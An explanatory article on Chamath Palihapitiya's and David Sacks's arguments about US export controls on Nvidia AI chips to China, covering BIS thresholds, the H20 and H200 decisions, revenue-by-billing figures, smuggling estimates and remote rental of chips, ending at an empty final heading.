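# Chamath Palihapitiya on US–China AI competition and chip export controls

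## Palihapitiya, Sacks and the US controls on AI chips

Chamath Palihapitiya is a venture capitalist who runs the investment firm Social Capital and co-hosts *All-In*, a weekly podcast on business, technology and politics. Since early 2025 he has argued publicly about how the United States should compete with China in artificial intelligence, particularly about export controls, the US rules that forbid the sale of sensitive technology abroad or require a licence for it. The controls discussed here cover AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, and the machines that make them. Palihapitiya's co-host David Sacks spent more than a year as the White House official for AI policy. Because both men appear on the podcast, it is easy to attribute one's statements to the other. Most of Palihapitiya's statements on chips are spoken remarks or short posts, so their dates and occasions matter.

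### Palihapitiya and Sacks

Palihapitiya comes from Galle in Sri Lanka and grew up in Canada, where he earned a degree in electrical engineering at the University of Waterloo. He joined Facebook in 2007, led its effort to add users, and left in 2011 to start Social Capital, which backed young technology companies such as Slack and Box. In 2018 he stopped managing other people's money and turned the firm into a family office to invest his own. *All-In*, which he hosts with Sacks and the investors Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg, made him known well beyond investing.

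His influence on policy is informal. Until 2019 he gave mostly to Democrats, about $1.3 million in all. He then moved towards the Republicans, and in June 2024 he co-hosted a fundraiser at Sacks's house in San Francisco that raised $12 million for Donald Trump. Axios wrote in June 2026 that his opinions "carry weight in The White House" and with hundreds of thousands of podcast listeners. The reporter made this judgement while introducing an interview with him, and it does not show that he influenced any particular decision on chips.

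Before the AI disputes, Palihapitiya's best-known remark about China concerned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has persecuted. In January 2022 he said on the podcast that "nobody cares" about them and that the issue ranked below the things he cared about. After wide criticism, he conceded that he had come across as insensitive and said he believed in universal human rights.

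Sacks held a formal position, at least for a time. Trump named him "AI and crypto czar" on 5 December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). "Czar" is Washington's nickname for an official who coordinates policy across departments. Sacks could shape the administration's line on AI and cryptocurrency, but he did not issue export licences. He was a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days. Mitchell notes in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) that he did not serve those days consecutively, so the job could last some fourteen months.

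On 26 March 2026 Sacks told Bloomberg Television that his time as a White House official was up, Reuters reported. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The council only makes recommendations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is also a member, according to Mitchell. Sacks was therefore still a White House official when the administration banned one Nvidia chip and later approved a stronger one, but he was only an outside adviser by the time of the July 2026 argument over open models.

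### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It sets technical thresholds, and a company that wants to sell a chip above them to a restricted country must apply for a licence. BIS may review applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse. Much of the policy fight since 2025 has been about which standard should apply to which chip.

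Three properties of a chip have mattered.

- *Processing performance* is how much arithmetic the chip can do. BIS scores it by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 manages about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.
- *Chip-to-chip bandwidth* is how fast chips exchange data with one another. Training a large model means splitting the work over thousands of chips, and slow links leave them waiting.
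- *Memory bandwidth* is how fast a chip moves data to and from its own memory. It matters greatly for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again and again as it produces text, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic.

A token is the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that companies use to price the use of AI models. An open model has trained weights (the numbers that make it work) that anyone can download and run. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds the most capable models. Billing location is the country to which a company invoices a sale. The chips may end up in a different country, so sales figures by billing location are weak evidence about who is using them.

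### The chronology, from EUV machines to the H200

The first important block was on EUV lithography machines, which print the finest chip circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. From 2018 the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep the machines out of China, and in 2019 the Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse. Chinese chipmakers have had to use older equipment since.

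Controls on the AI chips themselves followed in October 2022, under Joe Biden. From then on, BIS would set a limit, Nvidia would design a chip that met it, and BIS would change the limit. All four chips in the table belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation.

| Chip | Processing performance (BIS score) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Off limits since October 2022 |
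| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Legal until April 2025; licences on offer from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it crossed thresholds for both processing performance and chip-to-chip bandwidth, the latter set at 600 gigabytes a second. The H100 crossed both. Nvidia made the H800 legal to export by cutting its bandwidth to 400 gigabytes a second, without reducing its processing performance for AI work. In October 2023 BIS ended sales of the H800 by dropping the bandwidth test and limiting data-centre chips to a processing performance score of 4,800. It also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not combine smaller chips instead.

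Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's processing performance. Nvidia restored the fast links and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100, making it poor for training models but good for running them. Because BIS chose in 2023 to limit processing performance and not memory, the H20's specifications alone do not settle whether it was harmless or a gap in the controls.

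On 9 April 2025 the second Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth. The limit now covered the properties that Nvidia had kept high. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In the same month, Palihapitiya accused the company of getting around the controls.

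The Trump administration also loosened controls in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days, and it would have sorted all countries into tiers for buying advanced chips. Many accounts say that Trump's officials rescinded the rule that May, but BIS removed most of its text from the books only in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For eighteen months, exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

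The H20 ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.

The larger step came in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States. Trump called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This time Nvidia did not have to weaken the chip. The H200 has the H100's processing performance with faster and larger memory, so it is better than the chip the 2022 rule kept out. In January 2026 BIS wrote the decision into a rule that moved chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case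 review, subject to security and supply conditions. The H200 is well below both limits, and AMD's MI325X is just below them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Deliveries were slow to follow approvals. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) attributes the count to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. But in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia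 has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The Chinese government caused part of the delay by requiring its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, more than eight months after Trump's announcement. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

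Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Kress was standing in for Huang, who had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang by the end of November.

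The affair drew attention to a gap that no chip threshold could close, because a Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of importing one. The administration responded on 16 November with a rule described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which is a small cluster by the standards of a frontier lab. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-headquartered buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for writing such rules,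 but in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing this one.

At the start of December 2026 the law still allowed licences for the H200, but Nvidia had said that it was not shipping the chip. Chinese firms could still use the computing they already rented abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that were serving them above the threshold before the new rule came out had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, however, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China "that door must be slammed shut", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang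 of putting profit before national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang told the senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

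### Palihapitiya's financial interests

Palihapitiya has investments in several businesses affected by chip and AI policy. These investments do not show the reasons for his views, and the businesses would not all benefit from the same policies.

The largest known interest is Groq, which designs chips for running AI models and in which Social Capital was an early investor. In his annual letter for 2025, which Social Capital published on 22 April 2026, Palihapitiya wrote that the firm's portfolio turned upwards "when NVIDIA licensed Groq for $20B". Until that deal, in late December 2025, Groq was a small competitor of Nvidia's, so damage to Nvidia's standing in Washington might have helped it when he made his accusation in April 2025. But this incentive is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia can offer the chips it cannot sell in China to Groq's potential customers elsewhere. After the deal,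 Palihapitiya had gained a large sum from Nvidia, which if anything would incline him to favour the company.

His software company, 8090, gives him a different financial interest. He announced it in January 2024, promising to rebuild business software with 80% of the features at 90% less cost by using AI tools and offshore engineers. A company like that buys a lot of tokens, so it gains when models get cheaper, whoever makes them. Open models, many of the best of them Chinese, put pressure on the prices that frontier labs can charge, so restricting them would be against 8090's interest.

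In September 2025, Palihapitiya also launched American Exceptionalism Acquisition Corp. A, a listed shell company that raised $345 million to buy a business in energy, AI, decentralised finance or defence. An owner of such a business would tend to benefit from a government that treats AI as a national contest and spends accordingly.

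## April 2025: the accusation that Nvidia was getting around the controls

Palihapitiya set out his case against Nvidia on the All-In podcast on 19 April 2025, ten days after the administration told the company it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. He spoke for about six minutes in all. The show's page lists the segment under a heading that includes "plausible deniability by chipmakers selling to China-linked entities" (All-In, 2025). The unedited transcript of *Trump vs Harvard, Nvidia export controls, how DEI killed Hollywood* gives the argument in the order he made it.

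### What Palihapitiya argued

Calacanis, the moderator, mentioned Palihapitiya's stake in Groq and asked him whether the ban would slow China down in the short term but speed it up in the long term. Two other investors, Gavin Baker and Bill Gurley, had been giving a similar warning. Palihapitiya started from the view that controls work, replying that the technology was "extremely nontrivial" and that going without it "slows them down quite a bit".

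He then cited a 2017 plan from China's State Council, its cabinet. As he summarised it, China was to make "iconic advances" in AI by 2020, become a major engine of the industry by 2025 and occupy the "commanding heights" by 2030. The plan is evidence of China's goals and deadlines, but not of how it gets its chips.

Palihapitiya said Nvidia was not acting in the best interest of the United States. Part of his accusation was that it obeyed the export rules while defeating their purpose. When Washington barred the top chips, Nvidia brought out the H800, which he described as basically the same chip with slightly slower data transfer and "still really usable". Nvidia then designed the H20 explicitly for China. He is right about the redesigns, and he acknowledged that the H20 complied with the rules at the time.

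Palihapitiya asked for a chart of Nvidia's revenue and said that about 47% of it "goes to China and Chinese related countries". He thought a closer look would reveal "a whole raft of companies" set up to buy Nvidia chips and act as a "way station for China". He imagined an Acme Corporation springing up in Bhutan, Cambodia, Vietnam or Singapore and sending Nvidia a purchase order for $300 million to $800 million. In this scenario, the paperwork is in order, so Nvidia sells the chips and its people "look away".

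He also said that whenever American labs advanced, Alibaba or DeepSeek, both Chinese AI developers, released something as good or better. He suspected that diverted chips were the reason, and he called diversion "the only explanation" for orders far larger than the local markets could need. Later in the segment, he asked whether Bhutan had its own Cursor (a popular AI coding tool) or Cambodia had an AI shopping app that nobody had heard of.

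Palihapitiya said this arrangement gives Nvidia "plausible deniability." He predicted that the company would say it had sold to a company registered in Singapore and could not be expected to audit it. He contrasted this with China, which had restricted exports of rare earths the week before. Many factories depend on these metals, and some production lines had stopped. Chinese officials evidently knew who depended on their supply, so he thought the United States should be able to learn who depends on its chips. The comparison is useful but limited, because China was controlling goods as they left its own territory. The United States can do that too, but it is harder to follow a server after a buyer in a third country has resold it, or to find out who is using it over the internet.

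Palihapitiya's request was modest compared with the accusation. He said that, "at a minimum", the government should have a way to find out where the chips end up, and someone should have to disclose it. He said Chinese use of them "may be okay" and that the government should decide whether to allow it. He did not call for a wider ban or for penalties on Nvidia.

### The 47% figure

The number comes from a real table, but it does not measure sales to China. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report for the fiscal year that ended on 26 January 2025, divides revenue by billing location. Singapore, Taiwan and China with Hong Kong together account for $61.4 billion of the $130.5 billion total, or 47.0%. Palihapitiya later referred to "three Asian countries", which fits this sum, so he or whoever drew the chart almost certainly arrived at the figure this way.

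China with Hong Kong accounted for only 13 of the 47 percentage points. Singapore made up 18, but Nvidia explained in a footnote to the same table that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing while the products almost always go elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue. Two months before the episode, Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, said that products physically delivered there brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025).

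Suppose an American cloud company orders $100 million of AI servers for a data centre in Ohio. It handles its purchasing through a subsidiary in Singapore, so Nvidia sends the invoice there. A manufacturer in Taiwan assembles the servers, and a freight company flies them to Ohio. In the billing table, the whole $100 million counts as Singapore revenue and is part of Palihapitiya's 47%, although no chip has been to Singapore or China. If the Taiwanese manufacturer had instead bought the chips from Nvidia and sold finished servers to the American company, the revenue would have appeared under Taiwan and would still have been part of the 47%.

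That footnote is Nvidia's answer to the charge, since chips billed to Singapore are not necessarily shipped there. *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, an explainer on the company's billing through Singapore, quotes a later disclosure that over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States. This figure is Nvidia's own account of its customers and covers one quarter in mid-2025, after the period in Palihapitiya's chart. Even so, it is very hard to reconcile with reading the Singapore line as mostly Chinese demand.

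Nvidia has since changed its method. Its *Segment Information* (2026) sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculates the earlier years.

| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion (47%) | $77.5 billion (59%) |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion (18%) | Included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion (16%) | $23.6 billion (18%) |
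| China with Hong Kong | $17.1 billion (13%) | $25.0 billion (19%) |
| Other | $7.9 billion (6%) | $4.4 billion (3%) |

The new figures give Palihapitiya a little support. Chinese customers accounted for 19% of revenue, so Nvidia had billed almost $8 billion of their purchases outside China. That alone isn't evidence of lawbreaking, since the H20 was legal throughout the year and the total includes gaming graphics cards and other products. But Singapore's share of revenue falls to less than 3% in the new figures, and most of the revenue attributed to Taiwan seems to come from Western buyers. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the following year was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

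Neither method can rule out diversion. If a shell company bought servers from a Taiwanese or American manufacturer, the chip sale would appear under Taiwan or the United States, because Nvidia's customer is the manufacturer. Palihapitiya was right that the published accounts do not show where the chips end up, but he was wrong to treat those accounts as proof that the chips end up in China.

### Smuggling

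His description of the buyers has held up better than his number. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, collects alleged smuggling cases and notes that in most of them a little-known company ordered and received far more AI chips than it had any clear use for. These companies resemble the imaginary Acme Corporation.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, of running a smuggling operation, and he has pleaded not guilty. According to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot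 AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rented banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports on another group of buyers.

Almost all of this came out after April 2025. On the day, Palihapitiya mentioned only a report that a couple of Singaporeans had been arrested for trying to take chips into China, and said this was not quite what he had in mind.

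Sacks brought up a documented case. He said that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, had produced about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that went into Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese AI processor. TSMC said it had thought the dies were for a company that made Bitcoin mining chips. Sacks believed the United States was fining TSMC, but the Reuters report linked from All-In's page said only that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The case shows that a front company can get around the controls on a very large scale. It has no bearing on Nvidia's revenue, though, because the chips were Huawei's.

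In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the estimate of chip smuggling closest in time to the episode (CNAS 2025). It put the number of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because the figures come from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips would provide about 10% of China's computing power for training models and 6% for running them.

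A year later Epoch AI, a research group, added up the allegations of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power), or a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. Epoch also corrected for false reports and undiscovered cases, and made a second estimate from the number and size of dealers in the smuggling market. The second estimate draws partly on the CNAS work, so the two studies are not fully independent. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* notes a different kind of evidence, from customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

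These estimates imply far less smuggling than the 47% figure does. If Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, bought 136,000 chips for $4.6 billion as reported, it paid about $34,000 per chip. At that price, 140,000 smuggled chips would be worth just under $5 billion, or about 4% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025. For Palihapitiya's reading of the Singapore and Taiwan revenue lines to be right, the total would have to be closer to $44 billion. Smuggling on the scale that CNAS and Epoch estimate is a serious failure of enforcement, but it is roughly a tenth of what he implied.

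The Megaspeed case shows how hard the facts are to establish. Grunewald recounts that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many were found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. According to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), the company also says that the executive at the centre of the affair left in August 2025 and that it is conducting an internal inquiry. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records that there were no public charges at the start of December 2026.

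The US government knew more than Palihapitiya supposed. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and that in May 2025, a month after the episode, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. BIS could already trace a particular customer once it had grounds for suspicion, but it had no routine way of seeing where all the chips were.

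### Renting chips abroad

Unlike smuggling, much of the Chinese use of American chips outside China has been legal. Grunewald explains that renting the chips over the internet was generally legal if neither their owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Most of Megaspeed's known business is this kind of rental.

Palihapitiya did not separate smuggling chips into China from renting them to Chinese customers abroad. "Way station" suggests that the chips travel on to China, but he ended by saying that Chinese organisations were using most of the capacity, which would also be true of rented servers that never left Malaysia. The difference matters for policy because tracking a chip's location can expose smuggling but not rental. A rented chip is where its owner says it is, so only the customer list shows who benefits from it.

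Renting may well be the larger channel. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60%. The true share is unknown, so the figure only illustrates what is possible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 million to 4.8 million) and attributes most of it to domestic companies and remote access. Grunewald judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of the total.

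The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on data centres abroad, with its extra licences for Malaysia and four other countries, addressed this channel and several of the evasions Palihapitiya had in mind. Morrison Foerster point out that a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, that an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading work over linked data centres, and that the rule still applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Exporters must also report sales to exempt American buyers in the five countries. According to ABC News, overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users.

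This is close to the disclosure that Palihapitiya had asked for nineteen months earlier, but it adds a licence requirement. There is no sign that his remarks influenced it. Suppliers still have some room to claim ignorance, because the rule depends on what they know. In US export law, "knowledge" includes deliberately avoiding the facts, but officials still have to prove that a supplier did so. The legality of earlier rentals is now in dispute, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about it in the rule "significant but contestable".

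### Do the controls slow China down?

Palihapitiya said that lack of American technology slows China considerably, but also that Chinese labs were "at the same rate or one step ahead" at every turn. If the controls keep chips out and chips decide who leads, Chinese labs should have been clearly behind. He reconciled the two claims by assuming that so many chips got past the controls that China was never really short of them. But one could equally conclude that chips matter less than he supposed, or that Chinese labs were not keeping pace. He offered no measurement of their progress.

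The evidence on computing power suggests that the controls do limit China's access to AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time. Domestic production cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

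Leaked chips add a lot to China's legal stock but are few compared with what American companies have. If smuggling increases China's stock by a quarter, its share goes from about 5% to a little over 6%. If smuggled and rented chips together are almost half of what China uses, as Grunewald thinks, the share roughly doubles, to about 10%. These calculations are crude because they combine estimates made in different ways, but they would have to be far off for leakage to bring China level with the United States in chips.

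If Chinese models were as good as American ones in April 2025, diverted chips are unlikely to be the main reason. A single lab does not need a country's whole stock, and a good one can get more out of the chips it has. Many of those chips were also legal H800s and H20s, and Palihapitiya had just said that the H800 was nearly as good as the original. The redesigned chips he complained about are a simpler explanation for DeepSeek than his theory that chips were diverted through way stations.

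### Sacks in the same episode

Sacks, who was then still at the White House, spoke first. He called the first Trump administration's block on EUV machines "really farsighted". He justified the H20 ban by pointing to the chip's memory bandwidth, which he said had become more important than arithmetic speed for newer methods such as letting a model work through a problem at length before it answers. He stated his conclusion cautiously, as "a view that this chip is just frankly too good".

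He asked critics of the ban, such as Gurley, whether they would sell China everything, including a million of Nvidia's latest chips. If not, he argued, they were only disagreeing about where to draw the line. Friedberg was less sure that the ban would achieve much, because he expected China to build its own chip industry anyway.

When Calacanis asked Sacks about Palihapitiya's "explosive allegation", Sacks said it was a fact that companies had evaded the controls by both legal and illegal means, but he did not repeat the 47% figure or accuse Nvidia by name. He gave the TSMC case as his example. He thought that the Chinese government or Chinese companies were behind the shell companies, and that many Western firms chose to ignore the evasion because it was profitable. Sacks, who would later defend selling Nvidia's chips to China, supported stricter controls that day than Palihapitiya, who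 had asked only that officials be able to see where the chips went. Sacks wanted limits with fewer loopholes, more inspections and tougher enforcement. He also said that BIS was understaffed, at a time when the administration was cutting staff across the government.

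## Selling the H20 and H200 to China: Sacks's arguments and Palihapitiya's

In April 2025 Sacks thought the H20 was "too good" for China, but by July he was arguing that Nvidia should sell it there. He had worked out most of the argument in May, while defending chip sales to the Persian Gulf. Palihapitiya plainly agreed with him about the Gulf, but his view of sales to China is much less clear.

### The Gulf deals

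Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, and Sacks went to the region to discuss AI. Sacks explained the resulting framework on 24 May in the All-In episode *Bond crisis looming?* In October 2023 the Biden administration had begun requiring a specific licence for every advanced AI chip going to the region. The new terms let Gulf countries buy chips on two main conditions. They had to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for each dollar they spent on data centres at home, and American cloud companies had to own and operate at least 80% of the chips in the Gulf data centres.

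Sacks argued that the Gulf states would build data centres whatever the US government did. If they could not buy American chips, he said, they would buy Huawei's and run DeepSeek's models on them, and that combination might become the world standard. He compared this to competition between software platforms, where the company with the most partners and the biggest app store tends to win.

At this point Sacks's argument covered everywhere except China. Palihapitiya asked him whether Huang had just called export controls "kind of pointless". Sacks answered that Huang opposed all of them and was right about the Middle East. Sacks still thought controls on China made sense, because the most powerful chips have both military and civilian uses. Palihapitiya did not say whether he agreed with Sacks or Huang.

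Sacks also dismissed the worry that Gulf buyers would pass chips on to China. He said Nvidia's newest server cabinet was eight feet tall and weighed 3,600 pounds, so an inspector could just count the cabinets. Size is a poor safeguard, as the alleged smuggling of servers through Bangkok later suggested, and counting cabinets doesn't show who is renting them. The 80% condition is a stronger safeguard because it lets American companies choose the customers for most of the chips.

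Five weeks earlier, Palihapitiya had described shell companies in third countries sending Nvidia chips to China. He did not mention this when discussing the Gulf. The cases differ because the Gulf states have the money and ambition to use the chips themselves, while his hypothetical shell company, Acme Corporation, had no use for them.

He had argued a week before, in All-In's *Trump's Big Week*, that the deals were an answer to Belt and Road, China's programme of investment in other countries. By his estimate, China had put about $200 billion into Saudi Arabia and Qatar over fifteen years, whereas Trump had announced in one week $2 trillion of Gulf investment in the United States. He concluded that the region was now "100% aligned" with America. But he was comparing money he said China had already invested with promises the Gulf states had just made. He also claimed that four billion people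 live within a thousand miles of Saudi Arabia. That figure is far too high, because the area excludes all of China and most of India.

Palihapitiya was open about his stake in Groq, which had just announced a Saudi deal that he put at about $1.7 billion. He said Groq was the only company in its line of business with a US export licence for such work, so his investment gained directly from the policy he was praising. On 24 May he congratulated Sacks on the trip and said of the matching investment that cooperating like this "just makes a ton of sense".

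### Sacks's case for selling the H20

When the administration reopened H20 sales in July 2025, Sacks extended the Gulf argument to China. He said the H20 was an older chip, well short of Nvidia's best. If Nvidia could not sell it, he argued, Huawei would get the whole Chinese market and use the income to improve its products and compete around the world. He based this on his view that the country with the largest share of the world's AI market wins the race. On 1 August, in All-In's *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, he listed making America's technology the global standard among the main points of Trump's AI policy.

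Others in the industry share this worry. One takeaway from All-In's *Arm CEO Rene Haas on AI* (2025), an interview with the head of the British chip designer Arm, is that very strict controls could split the chip industry into rival systems.

In April 2025, Sacks had objected to the H20's memory bandwidth, not its age. The chip was old by July, since Nvidia had moved on to its Blackwell generation, but its bandwidth had not changed.

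The claim about Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Sacks said in May that China still had "some limitations" on production, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be a tiny fraction of Nvidia's. If Huawei sells everything it can make, banning the H20 mostly leaves Chinese companies short of chips rather than shifting many of their orders to Huawei, at least for the first few years. Sacks's argument is stronger over the longer term, because a guaranteed home market would help Huawei justify new factories and would push Chinese programmers to write for its chips.

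Extra income may not help Huawei much either. Friedberg said on the podcast in December 2025 that China's third state-backed chip fund had raised about $48 billion. China's most serious shortage is of EUV machines, which Huawei cannot buy at any price.

If the purpose is to keep customers away from Huawei, the government also works against it by taking 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales, and later 25% on the H200. Nvidia must either charge Chinese buyers more or accept a lower profit on each chip.

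Sacks and critics of the sales disagree most deeply, though, about what wins the race. Sacks measures success by the number of customers, while the critics measure it by computing power. A sale can therefore look like a success to him and a loss to them, because every chip that raises Nvidia's share of the Chinese market also gives Chinese labs more computing power.

### Why Sacks changed his position

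His April position rules out selling the H20, but his May position does not, because by then he had narrowed his objection to "our most powerful semiconductors". He does not seem to have explained publicly how a chip that was too good to sell in April became acceptable in July.

Sacks came closest to explaining his change of mind on 19 December 2025, in All-In's *Bernie Sanders* (2025), when he described Chinese progress. He was talking about chipmaking machines and did not offer this progress as his reason. He said engineers had expected the older, deep-ultraviolet machines that China can use to reach their limit at 14-nanometre chips, but Chinese companies had pushed them to 7 and then 5. Huawei also made up for weaker chips by linking 384 of them in one system, which performed about as well as an Nvidia rack but used far more power. If China has decent substitutes, withholding the H20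 achieves less, which would be a respectable reason to change one's mind.

Fortune (2026) instead describes the administration's relaxation of some controls as part of wider trade negotiations with Beijing. Both explanations could be true, but if the administration was using the chips as leverage in those talks, its decision did not depend on whether Sacks was right about Huawei.

### The H200 and its critics

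In December 2025 Trump agreed to the sale of the H200, which is harder to defend as a weak chip. It is six times better than the best chip then available to China, according to a figure credited to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The comparison is evidently with the H20, the best chip Nvidia had been allowed to sell there. The H200 has about 6.6 times the H20's processing performance but only 20% more memory bandwidth, so the sixfold gap matters most for training models, and the gain for running them is much smaller.

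Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council who worked on technology at the National Security Council until 2024, is one of the best-known defenders of the controls. The notes to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* list a paper of his whose title states that Huawei "can't catch Nvidia" and that the controls should remain. This directly answers Sacks, because if Huawei cannot catch up, the United States does not need to sell good chips to China to hold Huawei back.

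Delivering all the chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would add roughly 30% to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has available. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell about four times as many, which would have more than doubled the total.

Defenders of the sales can reply that Nvidia's Blackwell chips stay off limits and that Chinese labs are managing without American hardware anyway. According to a summary of All-In's *Socialists Sweep NYC, China Catches Up in Coding, AI Memory Crunch* (2026), GLM 5.2, a Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei chips, came close to matching the best American models of the time. This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can train a strong model, but little evidence of whether Huawei can supply the whole country.

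### What happened to the sales

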